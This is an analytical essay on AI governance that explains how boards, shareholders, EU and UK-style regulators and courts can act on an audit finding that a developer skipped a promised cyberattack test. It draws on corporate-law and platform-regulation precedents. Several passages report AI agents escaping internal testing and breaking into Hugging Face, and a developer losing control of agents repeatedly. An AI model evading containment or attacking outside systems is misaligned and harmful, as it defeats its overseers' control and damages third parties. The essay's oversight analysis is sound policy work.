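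If the auditor finishes the report on the skipped cyberattack test on June 1, it should send the same text to every committee member and to management at the same time. Managers can attach objections but can't change the text. The committee then meets the auditor with no executive present, to learn some of what the written report leaves out. Afterwards, it questions the engineers who released the model.

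Members with a conflict of interest should leave before anyone discusses how serious the finding is, because that discussion shapes the rest of the decision. The chief executive should never be on the committee. Directors who approved the spring release should step out, as should any whose firms sell computing power to the developer. Shareholdings are harder to deal with because young companies often pay their directors in stock, and a ban on shareholders might leave nobody to decide. The developer could reasonably pay committee members in cash, disclose their shareholdings and exclude anyone with most of their wealth in the company. If fewer than two members remain, the committee can bring in an outsider, such as a retired judge, or pass the case to the owners.

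The committee next classifies the finding by how dangerous the problem is now and whether the company broke a law or a promise. If a model can break into hospital networks, the committee needs to decide within 48 hours, even if nobody had promised to test for that ability. A violation that puts nobody in danger can wait 30 days, and managers can handle a misfiled log themselves. The skipped test is urgent until someone runs it, because nobody knows what the model can do. The auditor should propose the classification, and the committee should have to explain in writing any decision to lower it.

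The directors then hear management's case on whether the update counted as a "new model". They may have approved that phrase themselves, which helps them interpret it but also tempts them to choose whichever meaning clears the company. They should use the meaning an outside reader would have taken from the published framework. If that meaning proves impractical, they can change the wording for future models.

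When the committee orders a fix, it should name a person with the authority to do the work, set a deadline, and decide what restrictions apply until the work is done. If it orders the test by June 12 and there is no consequence for missing that date, managers will learn that its deadlines are flexible. It is better to cut off staff access to the model immediately and restore it only after the committee has seen the result, so that any delay hurts the people who can end it.

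Consequences for executives should depend on what they knew and what they did about it. A research head who honestly misread the rule might lose the power to approve releases for six months, while one who copied an old result into the file should be dismissed. The committee should look first at whoever could have stopped the release, since punishing the engineer who admitted the shortcut would teach others to keep quiet. A dismissed executive can still leave with a large payout. Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive in December 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, and he left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. A board could avoid this if the executive's contract already let it cancel unpaid stock after a serious safety breach.

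The committee should record its reasons, including any dissent, even though company lawyers often prefer short minutes because a plaintiff may read them later. A director who argued for the right decision will want proof of having done so, and a regulator will want the record when deciding whether the company already dealt with the problem.

Someone other than the person who made the repair should then test it, and how soon depends on what the committee ordered. Gomez and colleagues find that conclusions about a model's behavior go out of date quickly, while conclusions about governance last longer. The auditor should therefore repeat the cyberattack test before staff get the model back, but check the new release checklist over the next two releases. That check could take most of a year, since Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major release roughly every 110 days.

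A complete decision could fit on one page:

| Item | Committee's record |
|---|---|
| Finding | The company ran no cyberattack test on the spring model before giving it to staff. |
| Members excluded | One director, who approved the release. |
| Ruling, June 3 | The update was a "new model", so the company broke its framework. |
| Immediate order | Staff lose access to the model today. |
| Repair | The head of evaluations runs the test by June 12. The head of engineering changes the release system by June 30 so that it blocks any model without a logged result. |
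| Consequence | The head of research loses the power to approve releases for six months, and part of this year's bonus. |
| Retest | The auditor repeats the test by June 26 and checks the next two releases. |
| If a date passes | Access stays closed, and the committee informs the full board and the owners within two days. |

### What owners can do if the board does nothing

Owners can't normally order a safety test themselves, because company law puts the directors in charge of the business. But in most American companies, holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director or elect someone else at the next annual meeting. Some companies stagger directors' terms, so replacing them takes longer.

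Smaller shareholders in a listed company can propose a resolution, for example asking the board to publish how long it takes to fix what auditors find. Most resolutions are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they pass, and a controlling founder can easily defeat them. In 2019 about 68% of the votes from Facebook's outside investors backed a proposal for an independent chair, which failed because Mark Zuckerberg held most of the votes. A large protest vote can still embarrass a board.

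Legal authority to remove an executive can also be weak in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and told the public only that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left. An auditor's finding might not have kept those directors on the board, but it would have given employees a specific reason for the dismissal.

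Shareholders can also sue the directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company. They usually have to show first that the board can't decide impartially whether to sue.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs most of these suits. OpenAI Group, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are all Delaware corporations, so their directors have a duty of oversight that Delaware courts have developed since 1996.

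That year, a Delaware judge approved the settlement of a suit against the directors of Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for informing them whether the company obeys the law. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors can breach this duty either by failing to set up any such system or by having one and consciously ignoring the information it provides.

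A plaintiff has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough. For more than two decades, judges dismissed most of these suits before the plaintiffs could question any directors.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* made it easier in 2019 for shareholders to sue directors for failing to oversee a company. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had seen positive tests, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had handled safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the board had to make an effort to monitor it directly.

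In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that, after the first 737 MAX crash, directors treated it mainly as a public relations problem. The judge let them proceed with both claims, that the directors lacked a system for monitoring safety and that they ignored a warning. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Neither case went to trial, so the rulings are clearer about what shareholders have to allege than about what they have to prove.

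Preventing catastrophic misuse is plausibly mission critical for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose main business is frontier AI. The argument is harder to make against Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising.

A committee like the one in the Accord would help directors defend against the first kind of claim, because they could show that they had a system. It would also expose them to the second kind if they ignored what the system produced. An adverse audit report is a dated warning to them, so if they read in June that nobody had tested the model and did nothing before a break-in in September, they could hardly argue that they didn't know.

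Shareholders are also more likely to obtain such a report. Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect some company records before they sue. In 2025, lawmakers narrowed this right mostly to formal records, such as minutes and materials given to the board. A report sent to the committee should qualify. The Illinois Act allows a report to go no further than a compliance manager, and shareholders might not be able to inspect one that did not reach the committee.

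The report may also show that the company broke a law. Delaware judges are much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegality than for taking a bad business risk, so breaking the voluntary Accord would add little to a suit. But California's SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and Illinois will do so from 2028, so skipping a promised test can also break the law.

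Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert they chose with reasonable care, so a clean report from a shallow audit can help protect them even if it reveals little about the models. A director who worries mainly about lawsuits may therefore prefer an AAL-1 audit to a deeper one. Judges can discourage this by asking whether the directors knew how little the auditor had examined.

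### Who has the final say at each developer

OpenAI has the most elaborate arrangement. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, can appoint and remove all the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models, although it held only about a quarter of the shares after the October 2025 restructuring. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before allowing the restructuring. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) mentions only general concessions on safety and charitable assets.

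Delaware's conditions are more specific. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. As far as is publicly known, no other large developer has published a comparable instruction to its directors.

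The two boards still overlap heavily. Delaware required only that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has joined the committee. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also thinks outsiders should judge developers by behavior and results they can verify.

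The committee's best-known power, a veto over releases, could not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, because the break-in happened during internal testing. California has since sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed signs in the weeks before the break-in that agents had escaped, and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has found. No court has ruled on the allegations. If OpenAI did miss those signs, the committee needed faster information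 more than stronger powers.

Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose directors. Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the board in April 2026. The trustees can replace directors who ignore an audit finding, though they don't rule on findings themselves. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and investors would be most tempted to try that when the trustees were blocking something profitable.

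At the other three developers, founders control a majority of the votes. Zuckerberg has roughly 60% at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half at Alphabet, though neither runs the company day to day. Musk has a majority at SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. A committee at Meta or SpaceX that stopped a release would be overruling Zuckerberg or Musk, who can replace its members.

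Derivative suits matter more at such companies because outside shareholders can't win a vote. These suits have had some success at Alphabet. After shareholders sued over its antitrust troubles, the company agreed in 2025 to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to set up a separate board committee for it. SpaceX would be harder to sue because it is a Texas corporation. Delaware's rulings don't bind its directors, and Texas now lets some companies set a minimum holding, as high as 3% of the stock, for shareholders who want to bring a derivative suit. The merger valued SpaceX at $1.25 trillion, so 3% would be worth $37.5 billion.

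### Facebook's privacy committee

Facebook, now Meta, has already tried a version of what the Accord describes, under much stronger legal pressure. In 2012 it accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to settle charges that it had deceived users about privacy. The order required it to run a privacy program and hire an outside assessor to report on the program every two years for 20 years.

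The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. But Facebook had known since December 2015 that an app developer had passed data on millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The public learned the scale in 2018, when the press reported in March that about 50 million profiles were involved and Facebook estimated in April that up to 87 million people were affected. For its report, PwC had relied heavily on what Facebook's managers chose to tell it.

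In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook and issued a new order requiring its board to create an independent privacy committee. Other independent directors had to nominate the committee's members, and only a supermajority could remove them. The committee had to approve the compliance officers, and Zuckerberg could not fire them alone. He also had to certify compliance to the FTC personally, and a false certification could bring civil and criminal penalties. The new assessor had to gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on managers' statements, and it had to brief the committee regularly.

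Rohit Chopra, one of two FTC commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected that it left Facebook's financial incentives unchanged. The company would still make its money by collecting personal data, and it could still decide for itself how much privacy to offer.

The results since then are mixed. The new assessor's first report found several gaps and weaknesses, so the stricter rules on evidence seem to have worked. In May 2023 the FTC called these gaps a substantial risk to the public and accused Meta of further breaches, including misleading parents about a messaging app for children. It proposed barring Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program complied. Meta called this a political stunt and fought it in court, and two years later the FTC still hadn't made a final decision. Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on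 privacy since 2019.

The committee's own contribution is hard to judge because its deliberations are private. Outsiders can't tell whether it ever delayed a product, or whether managers fixed problems to avoid having to explain them to it. An AI safety committee could publish how many serious findings it received, how many it resolved on time and how many releases it delayed, without revealing secrets.

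Shareholders also sued the directors, in a Delaware case that began in 2018. They alleged that the board had let Facebook violate the 2012 order and had then overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The plaintiffs sought about $8 billion, and the case settled for $190 million on the second day of trial in July 2025. Seven years is far too long to wait for a decision on an AI model, though the prospect of such a trial may influence directors much earlier.

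A legal order backed Facebook's committee, and the FTC could return to court if the company ignored it. The Accord's committees have no such order and no regulator that can go to court to enforce one, so the written procedure and the owners' powers matter more.

### Why owners should decide, and why they might not

The best argument for deciding inside the company is that a company can make changes at once. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a judge may take years to rule. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI said it was already tightening controls on its agents and testing them in more isolated environments, though those changes may or may not be good enough.

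Boards can also find out more than outside investigators can. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A director can ask for the original logs and propose dismissing a manager who refuses to provide them. Most directors lack the expertise to read the logs, but they can hire someone who has it.

A board can also act on dangers the law doesn't cover. If a developer has followed a weak framework, a prosecutor has no breach to sue over, but the board can still switch off a model because it is dangerous, then write a stricter framework.

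The company gets the revenue from an early release, while outsiders may bear most of the harm, as Hugging Face did. Directors who approved an ambitious schedule will find it hard to rule that the schedule caused the breach. They also know that a rival may win the customers if they wait. They can't easily agree with rivals that everyone will wait, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

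Nonprofit control reduces this conflict but does not remove it. The OpenAI Foundation has a charitable mission, but most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI Group, so a delay that lowers the company's value also leaves the Foundation less to give away. Anthropic's trustees own no shares, so they can be stricter, but they still depend on Anthropic to tell them when something has gone wrong unless the auditor may contact them directly.

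## How a public regulator should decide

A regulator earns nothing when a developer releases a model early, so its officials can order a delay more easily than a board can. But they know the company less well than its directors do, and they have to defend their ruling in court, where lawyers will examine every line.

A regulator should check every fact in an auditor's report that could change the outcome and accept the rest unless the developer contests it. Officials who are short of time may instead copy the auditor's conclusions into a ruling that fails when the developer produces a log the auditor overlooked. Others may distrust auditors whom developers choose and pay, and spend months repeating the whole audit to establish facts that nobody disputes.

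### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has broader powers for this work than any American authority today. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model rules to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission, mostly through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

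A regulator can start by demanding documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* covers the documentation a developer must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. That probably includes the unredacted audit report of a developer that also operates in Illinois, so an official in Brussels might be able to read pages that the Illinois attorney general cannot.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the Commission demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access that employees have. The Commission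 can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare the model for their tests.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert had with the developer under review, or any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts would count against many of the firms that now assess frontier models, because developers are their customers, but wouldn't automatically disqualify them. A developer's own auditor can be a useful witness, but the Commission should not appoint that auditor to check its own work.

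Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine. The Commission can request risk reduction only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and a private auditor's report can't replace that evaluation, however thorough it is. The Commission can request a withdrawal without such an evaluation if the withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate", so it could find withdrawal procedurally easier to request than a risk-reduction measure such as a better filter.

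The Commission can also impose interim measures before it opens a case, if waiting would risk serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning the evidence would show a breach if nobody rebutted it. The Commission kept this power although CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, objected in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) that the AI Act gives no such power over models and that the draft rules gave developers no right to be heard.

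CCIA Europe's complaint about hearings is the weaker of its two objections. Article 94 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces, already gives model developers the procedural rights in EU market surveillance law, including a hearing, which can follow the measure if the matter is urgent. The other objection is harder to dismiss, because procedural rules can't add powers that the Act does not grant. A court may have to settle the point, and could find the power invalid after the Commission has already used it in an emergency.

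### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The AI Act does not require frontier developers to hire a private auditor every year. The nearest equivalent is in the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, which apply when the model is already proven comparably safe or the developer can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The Code is voluntary, and developers can rely on it to comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

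When a developer claims the exception for unavailable evaluators, the AI Office should ask to see the offers it made. A developer could offer two weeks of poor access, find that no serious evaluator accepts, and report that none was available.

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the evaluation duty. A developer that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

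These evaluators examine a model but don't check whether the company kept its promises. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that their results reach the AI Office in a report the developer submits before release. Officials should ask the evaluator for its original report and compare it with the developer's, since a developer can quote an outside test accurately and still omit its most awkward result.

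### No European ruling by early December 2026

The Commission has started sending formal requests for information, but by early December it had not ruled against or fined any developer under these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests covered safety, security, monitoring and independent external evaluations. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright.

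In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins at other organizations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that their replies arrived on November 24. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

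The companies have a serious legal defense. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether that exemption covers a model that escapes from a test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argues that the Act applies once the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Act also requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which supports the Commission's position. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules, so the companies may argue that it cannot impose fines retroactively.

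The skipped cyberattack test raises the same problem. If the spring model never left the company, the developer would call it a model in development. The Commission could avoid that argument by asking whether the developer used the same faulty checklist for a model it did sell.

### From an audit report to a ruling

Suppose the developer later put the spring model on sale in Europe, still without running the test, and the regulator now has the audit report. The steps below would suit any regulator, but the examples come mainly from the EU because it already has detailed rules.

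#### Triage

A named official should read the report within five working days and record what will happen next. The official needs to know whether anyone is in danger now, whether the regulator has power over the conduct, and whether evidence could disappear. If a model is in public use without a cyberattack test, the case is urgent until someone tests it.

The regulator should trust the auditor's finding most at this stage, because opening an inquiry that finds nothing wrong does little harm. A documented finding should be enough for the regulator to ask questions and tell the company to keep its logs. The regulator should put less trust in the auditor's view of how serious the matter is, because an auditor who compares records with a framework may call a gap minor even though it concerns a dangerous model.

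Officials should also check a few randomly chosen clean reports each year, especially from AAL-1 audits. If they investigate only when an auditor reports problems, developers will learn that they are safer hiring auditors who don't look hard for problems.

#### Gathering evidence

To check the report of the skipped test, investigators need the version of the framework in force at the time, the original release log and an account from whoever approved the release. They could probably collect these in two weeks. If all three match the report, investigators gain nothing by repeating the auditor's other interviews.

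Investigators should also get the auditor's working papers and look for evidence that helps the developer. For example, the team may have run a test that appears to have been skipped, but under another name. If the auditor found three missing logs in a sample of ten, investigators must check how the auditor chose the ten before assuming that 30% of all logs are missing.

Sometimes the auditor's record is the only evidence left, because the company has changed or deleted the model. If the regulator then insisted on gathering all the evidence again itself, it would have no case. The regulator can rely on the record if it knows who made it, who has kept it since and whether anyone could have altered it.

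#### Stating the suspected breach

The regulator now writes down which duty it thinks the developer broke, on which dates, and what evidence supports that. EU law calls these preliminary findings. Officials shouldn't simply attach the audit report, because the auditor compared the developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, and the regulator has to compare that conduct with the law. Under the Illinois Act, breaking a framework is itself a violation, but under the AI Act the Commission would have to explain why the omission meant that the developer failed to assess a systemic risk.

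The auditor's compliance opinion is useful here as an argument that a competent reader found persuasive. If the auditor read "new model" to include updates, the regulator can adopt the auditor's reasoning, but it has to state that reasoning as its own.

#### Hearing the developer

In the EU, a developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* shows that the draft allowed 14. The answer can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. Three weeks is reasonable for responding to a finding about one missing test but tight for disputing how a model behaves. The developer can ask for more time.

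The developer must be able to see the evidence, including material that other companies consider secret. The EU lets a few named outside lawyers and technical experts read most of the file without redactions, on condition that they do not show it to their client. A regulator could use the same method for an auditor's notes about a dangerous capability.

The EU rules provide for written observations and do not mention an oral hearing. That is a weakness if the case depends on what an engineer told the auditor. The developer should be able to question the auditor in front of the people who will decide, because a finding that holds up under questioning is much more reliable than one that has only been edited.

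#### Making the determination

The officials who decide a case should not have led the investigation. They first settle whether the developer skipped the test, then whether that broke a legal duty, and then whether the developer acted intentionally or negligently, because the AI Act allows a fine only if it did. The auditor's evidence can settle whether the developer skipped the test. It can also show what the engineers knew, but the officials, not the auditor, judge the engineers' state of mind.

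The regulator should explain in its ruling where it disagrees with the auditor and why. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether officials found better evidence or gave way to the developer. If the earlier version's test did cover the update, the regulator should clear the developer and publish its reasoning so that auditors read the clause the same way next time.

#### Setting the sanction

The regulator should decide on the repair before the fine. The auditor's recommendations are a good starting list, but the regulator should ask whether each one would have prevented this breach. For example, software that blocks any model that lacks a logged result would have stopped the spring release, unlike a new training course for engineers.

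During talks with the AI Office, a developer in the EU can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This can get the problem fixed within weeks, but possibly without a ruling on what happened. The Commission should accept commitments only if they include a deadline and a retest by an outside party.

The European Commission's *Article 101* ties the fine to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and requires the Commission to take account of commitments under the Code. Because duration affects the fine, the auditor's dates matter a lot. A log showing that the developer ran the test on day 10 could reduce a 90-day breach to 10 days.

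#### Review by a court

A developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The judges will examine the Commission's reasons, so the Commission will need to justify the fine with more than the auditor's conclusion. If officials checked the decisive facts themselves, a mistake elsewhere in the audit report need not invalidate the Commission's decision.

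### What audits of online platforms add

The EU already combines private audits with public rulings under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. In the last two cases, the auditor must also recommend specific measures.

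The platform then has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the recommendations. It may reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe any other measures it has taken to fix the breach. It must send the Commission the complete audit report and its response, and publish both within three months of receiving the audit, with confidential passages removed. Illinois could easily adopt the same duties, which would give its attorney general the full report and a written explanation for each rejected recommendation.

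The overall opinion is much less useful because a negative conclusion on any obligation makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with a small paperwork failure can get the same grade as one that deceives its users.

The case of X, the social network, shows how far the audit and the ruling can diverge. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024. X's first audit, by FTI Consulting, came out later that year with a negative overall opinion. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It ruled that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users about whether anyone had verified an account, that its advertising archive lacked required information, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

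Both the auditor and the Commission found failings at X, but the audit can't have prompted the Commission's proceedings, which were already a year old when it appeared. The Commission gathered its own evidence on three specific practices. It also had to decide what counts as deceiving a user, which a checklist can't settle. The case should discourage anyone who expects regulators to first learn of a breach from a yearly audit, though the timing partly reflects how new the law was.

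The decision gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing its advertising archive and researchers' access. The DSA requires such a plan to include an independent audit of the repairs, so auditors have a second role after a ruling. This task is narrower and easier, because the regulator has already said what the company must do. X has challenged the decision in court, so even this comparatively simple case was still open two years after it began.

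### British reviewers who investigate, and a committee that decides

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a review of a bank or other financial firm by a "skilled person", usually an accountancy or consultancy. The power comes from section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The FCA sets the questions and either appoints the reviewer or approves the firm's choice, and the firm pays. If the firm hires the reviewer, the contract must allow the reviewer to speak to the FCA and require the reviewer to pass on serious concerns.

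A regulator that has one remaining doubt after reading an annual AI audit could ask a reviewer to check that point alone, without paying for another full audit or waiting for the next one. For example, it could ask whether the developer skipped the cyberattack test on any other model that year.

Even a good review doesn't guarantee a ruling. In 2014 the FCA commissioned a review of a unit at Royal Bank of Scotland that dealt with struggling small businesses. The reviewers reported in 2016 that inappropriate treatment of customers was widespread. Two years later the FCA said it could not discipline the bank because most of this lending fell outside its powers. It also said that a case against senior managers had no reasonable prospect of success. Checking jurisdiction early would not have helped the customers, but everyone would have known what the review could achieve. The Commission faces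 a similar question about its jurisdiction over models that cause harm during testing.

In contested penalty cases at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Regulatory Decisions Committee decides instead of the investigators, who bring it the evidence. The committee has its own lawyers, and its members, apart from the chair, are not FCA employees. It issues a warning notice and hears the firm before it decides. A firm that disagrees can go to an independent tribunal, which considers the evidence afresh.

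The arrangement became stricter after a case against the insurer Legal & General. The FCA's predecessor fined it £1.1 million in 2003 for failings in its sale of mortgage-linked savings policies, relying partly on PwC's review of a sample of customer files. In 2005 a tribunal found faults in the firm's procedures but rejected the claim that the sample proved widespread mis-selling, and cut the fine to £575,000. The regulator then gave its committee separate lawyers and restricted private contact between investigators and committee members.

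PwC's work helped by directing the regulator to a real problem. But the regulator relied too heavily on the sample, and the people who had built the case were poorly placed to notice this. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake with a handful of failed tests.

Decisions take longer when the people who make them are separate from those who investigate. In 2021 the FCA let its staff take more of the urgent decisions, such as restricting a firm's business, while leaving contested penalties to the committee. The same split makes sense for AI. Officials who know the case can restrict a dangerous model for a few weeks, and others should decide whether to fine the developer.

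In the EU, the Commission both investigates and decides, and developers have to rely mostly on the court to correct its mistakes. The AI procedure does not mention a hearing officer, the independent official who protects companies' procedural rights in EU competition cases. The Commission could add one without changing who decides.

### What one breach could cost

If a developer had $20 billion in revenue last year and left one breach open for 90 days, the maximum penalty would depend heavily on where the case was brought.

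| Law | Calculation | Maximum | Time the developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, first violation | Fixed limit | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| Illinois Act, subsequent violation | Fixed limit | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million × 90 days | $90 million | 39 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3% × $20 billion | $600 million | 11 days |

The two Illinois figures are alternatives, and neither rises with the number of days the breach stays open.

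The $90 million figure depends on the federal bill's rule that each day counts separately, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms. It would fall to $1 million if a court counted only the release day.

The EU limit on fines is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit doesn't rise with each day of a breach, though a longer breach can justify a fine closer to it. The preceding year is probably the one before the decision, as in EU competition law, so a fast-growing developer could raise its own maximum by dragging out the case. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, the limit applies to the whole corporate group. Google's maximum would then be based on Alphabet's revenue, which passed $400 billion in 2025, and would be above $12 billion.

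Whether any of these fines would deter a developer depends on what it gains. If skipping the test let it release a product two weeks early and earn an extra $42 million, the Illinois maximum would still leave it with $41 million. If regulators caught only one such breach in five, the fine would have to reach $210 million to cancel the expected gain, and only the EU limit is that high.

Regulators rarely impose these maximum fines. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, yet the Commission's first fine under it was €120 million. An order to stop selling the model would often worry a developer more than a fine, because the developer would lose revenue every day until it met the regulator's requirements.

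### Too few experts, too close, too exposed

Regulators may lack the staff to check what auditors tell them. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that auditing advanced AI could take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on other things. If its few model testers are busy with one developer, a finding about another will wait, or officials will accept the auditor's word because they can't check it.

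Private auditors reduce this problem, provided the regulator keeps enough experts to challenge them. Developers could pay for those experts. Under the DSA, the Commission charges the largest platforms a yearly supervision fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A fee based on income would raise little from AI developers that lose money, so theirs should be based on revenue or spending on computing. A small regulator should also ask for less at a time, choosing the most decisive logs and no more than it can read.

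Capture can affect even a well-staffed regulator. Officials who work with the same six companies for years may start to see a skipped test as a normal engineering compromise, and some will hope for a job at one of those companies. Long bans on such moves would make hiring even harder, so shorter bans on working for a company the official has investigated seem more sensible. It would also help to rotate investigators between developers and publish every decision to close a serious finding. These measures don't fully replace a decision maker outside the investigating team.

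Political pressure can come from foreign governments as well as the regulator's own. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine on X an attack on American technology platforms. Later that month, the United States barred five people from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA. Bloomberg reports that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen the dispute, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

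Officials may delay a justified case, or pursue a weak one to look independent. Neither the DSA nor the AI procedure sets a deadline for a final decision, so officials can delay a case without drawing attention. The Commission could publish a timetable when it opens a case and publicly explain any missed date. It could also apply the same triage rules to a French developer as to an American one and publish the results.

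A company that faces political interference from a regulator can get reasons, a hearing and review by a judge, while a hospital that suffers a cyberattack because a board put its launch date first has no say in the board's decision. This difference is a reason to prefer a regulator, even though supporters of leaving these decisions to boards would say that politics makes it unfit to judge any developer.

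## What an audit report does in court, and what auditors answer for

People harmed by an AI model can sue the developer without waiting for a board or a regulator to act. A damaging audit report may help them show that the developer knew about a danger, while a clean one may help the developer show that it took reasonable care. A legislature can also give developers with a clean audit legal protection against such claims, as a 2025 California bill would have done.

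In a hypothetical case, a California developer skips the cyberattack test it promised to run on a new version of its model in March, and an engineer copies the earlier version's passing result into the release file. The auditor accepts the file and reports in May that the company complied with its framework. In September, a customer's agent running on the model breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down its infusion pumps. A patient suffers brain damage and sues the developer for $5 million.

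### Evidence of knowledge and evidence of care

The patient would normally have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused her injury. California's AB 316 bars the developer from arguing in its defense that the agent caused the harm autonomously, as O'Melveny explains, but the developer can still argue that something else caused it, such as the hospital's outdated software.

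An adverse report would have helped her a great deal. If the auditor had told managers in May that nobody had tested the model, she could show that they knew four months before the break-in. That might also expose the company to punitive damages, which a California jury can add when a company's leaders consciously disregard other people's safety.

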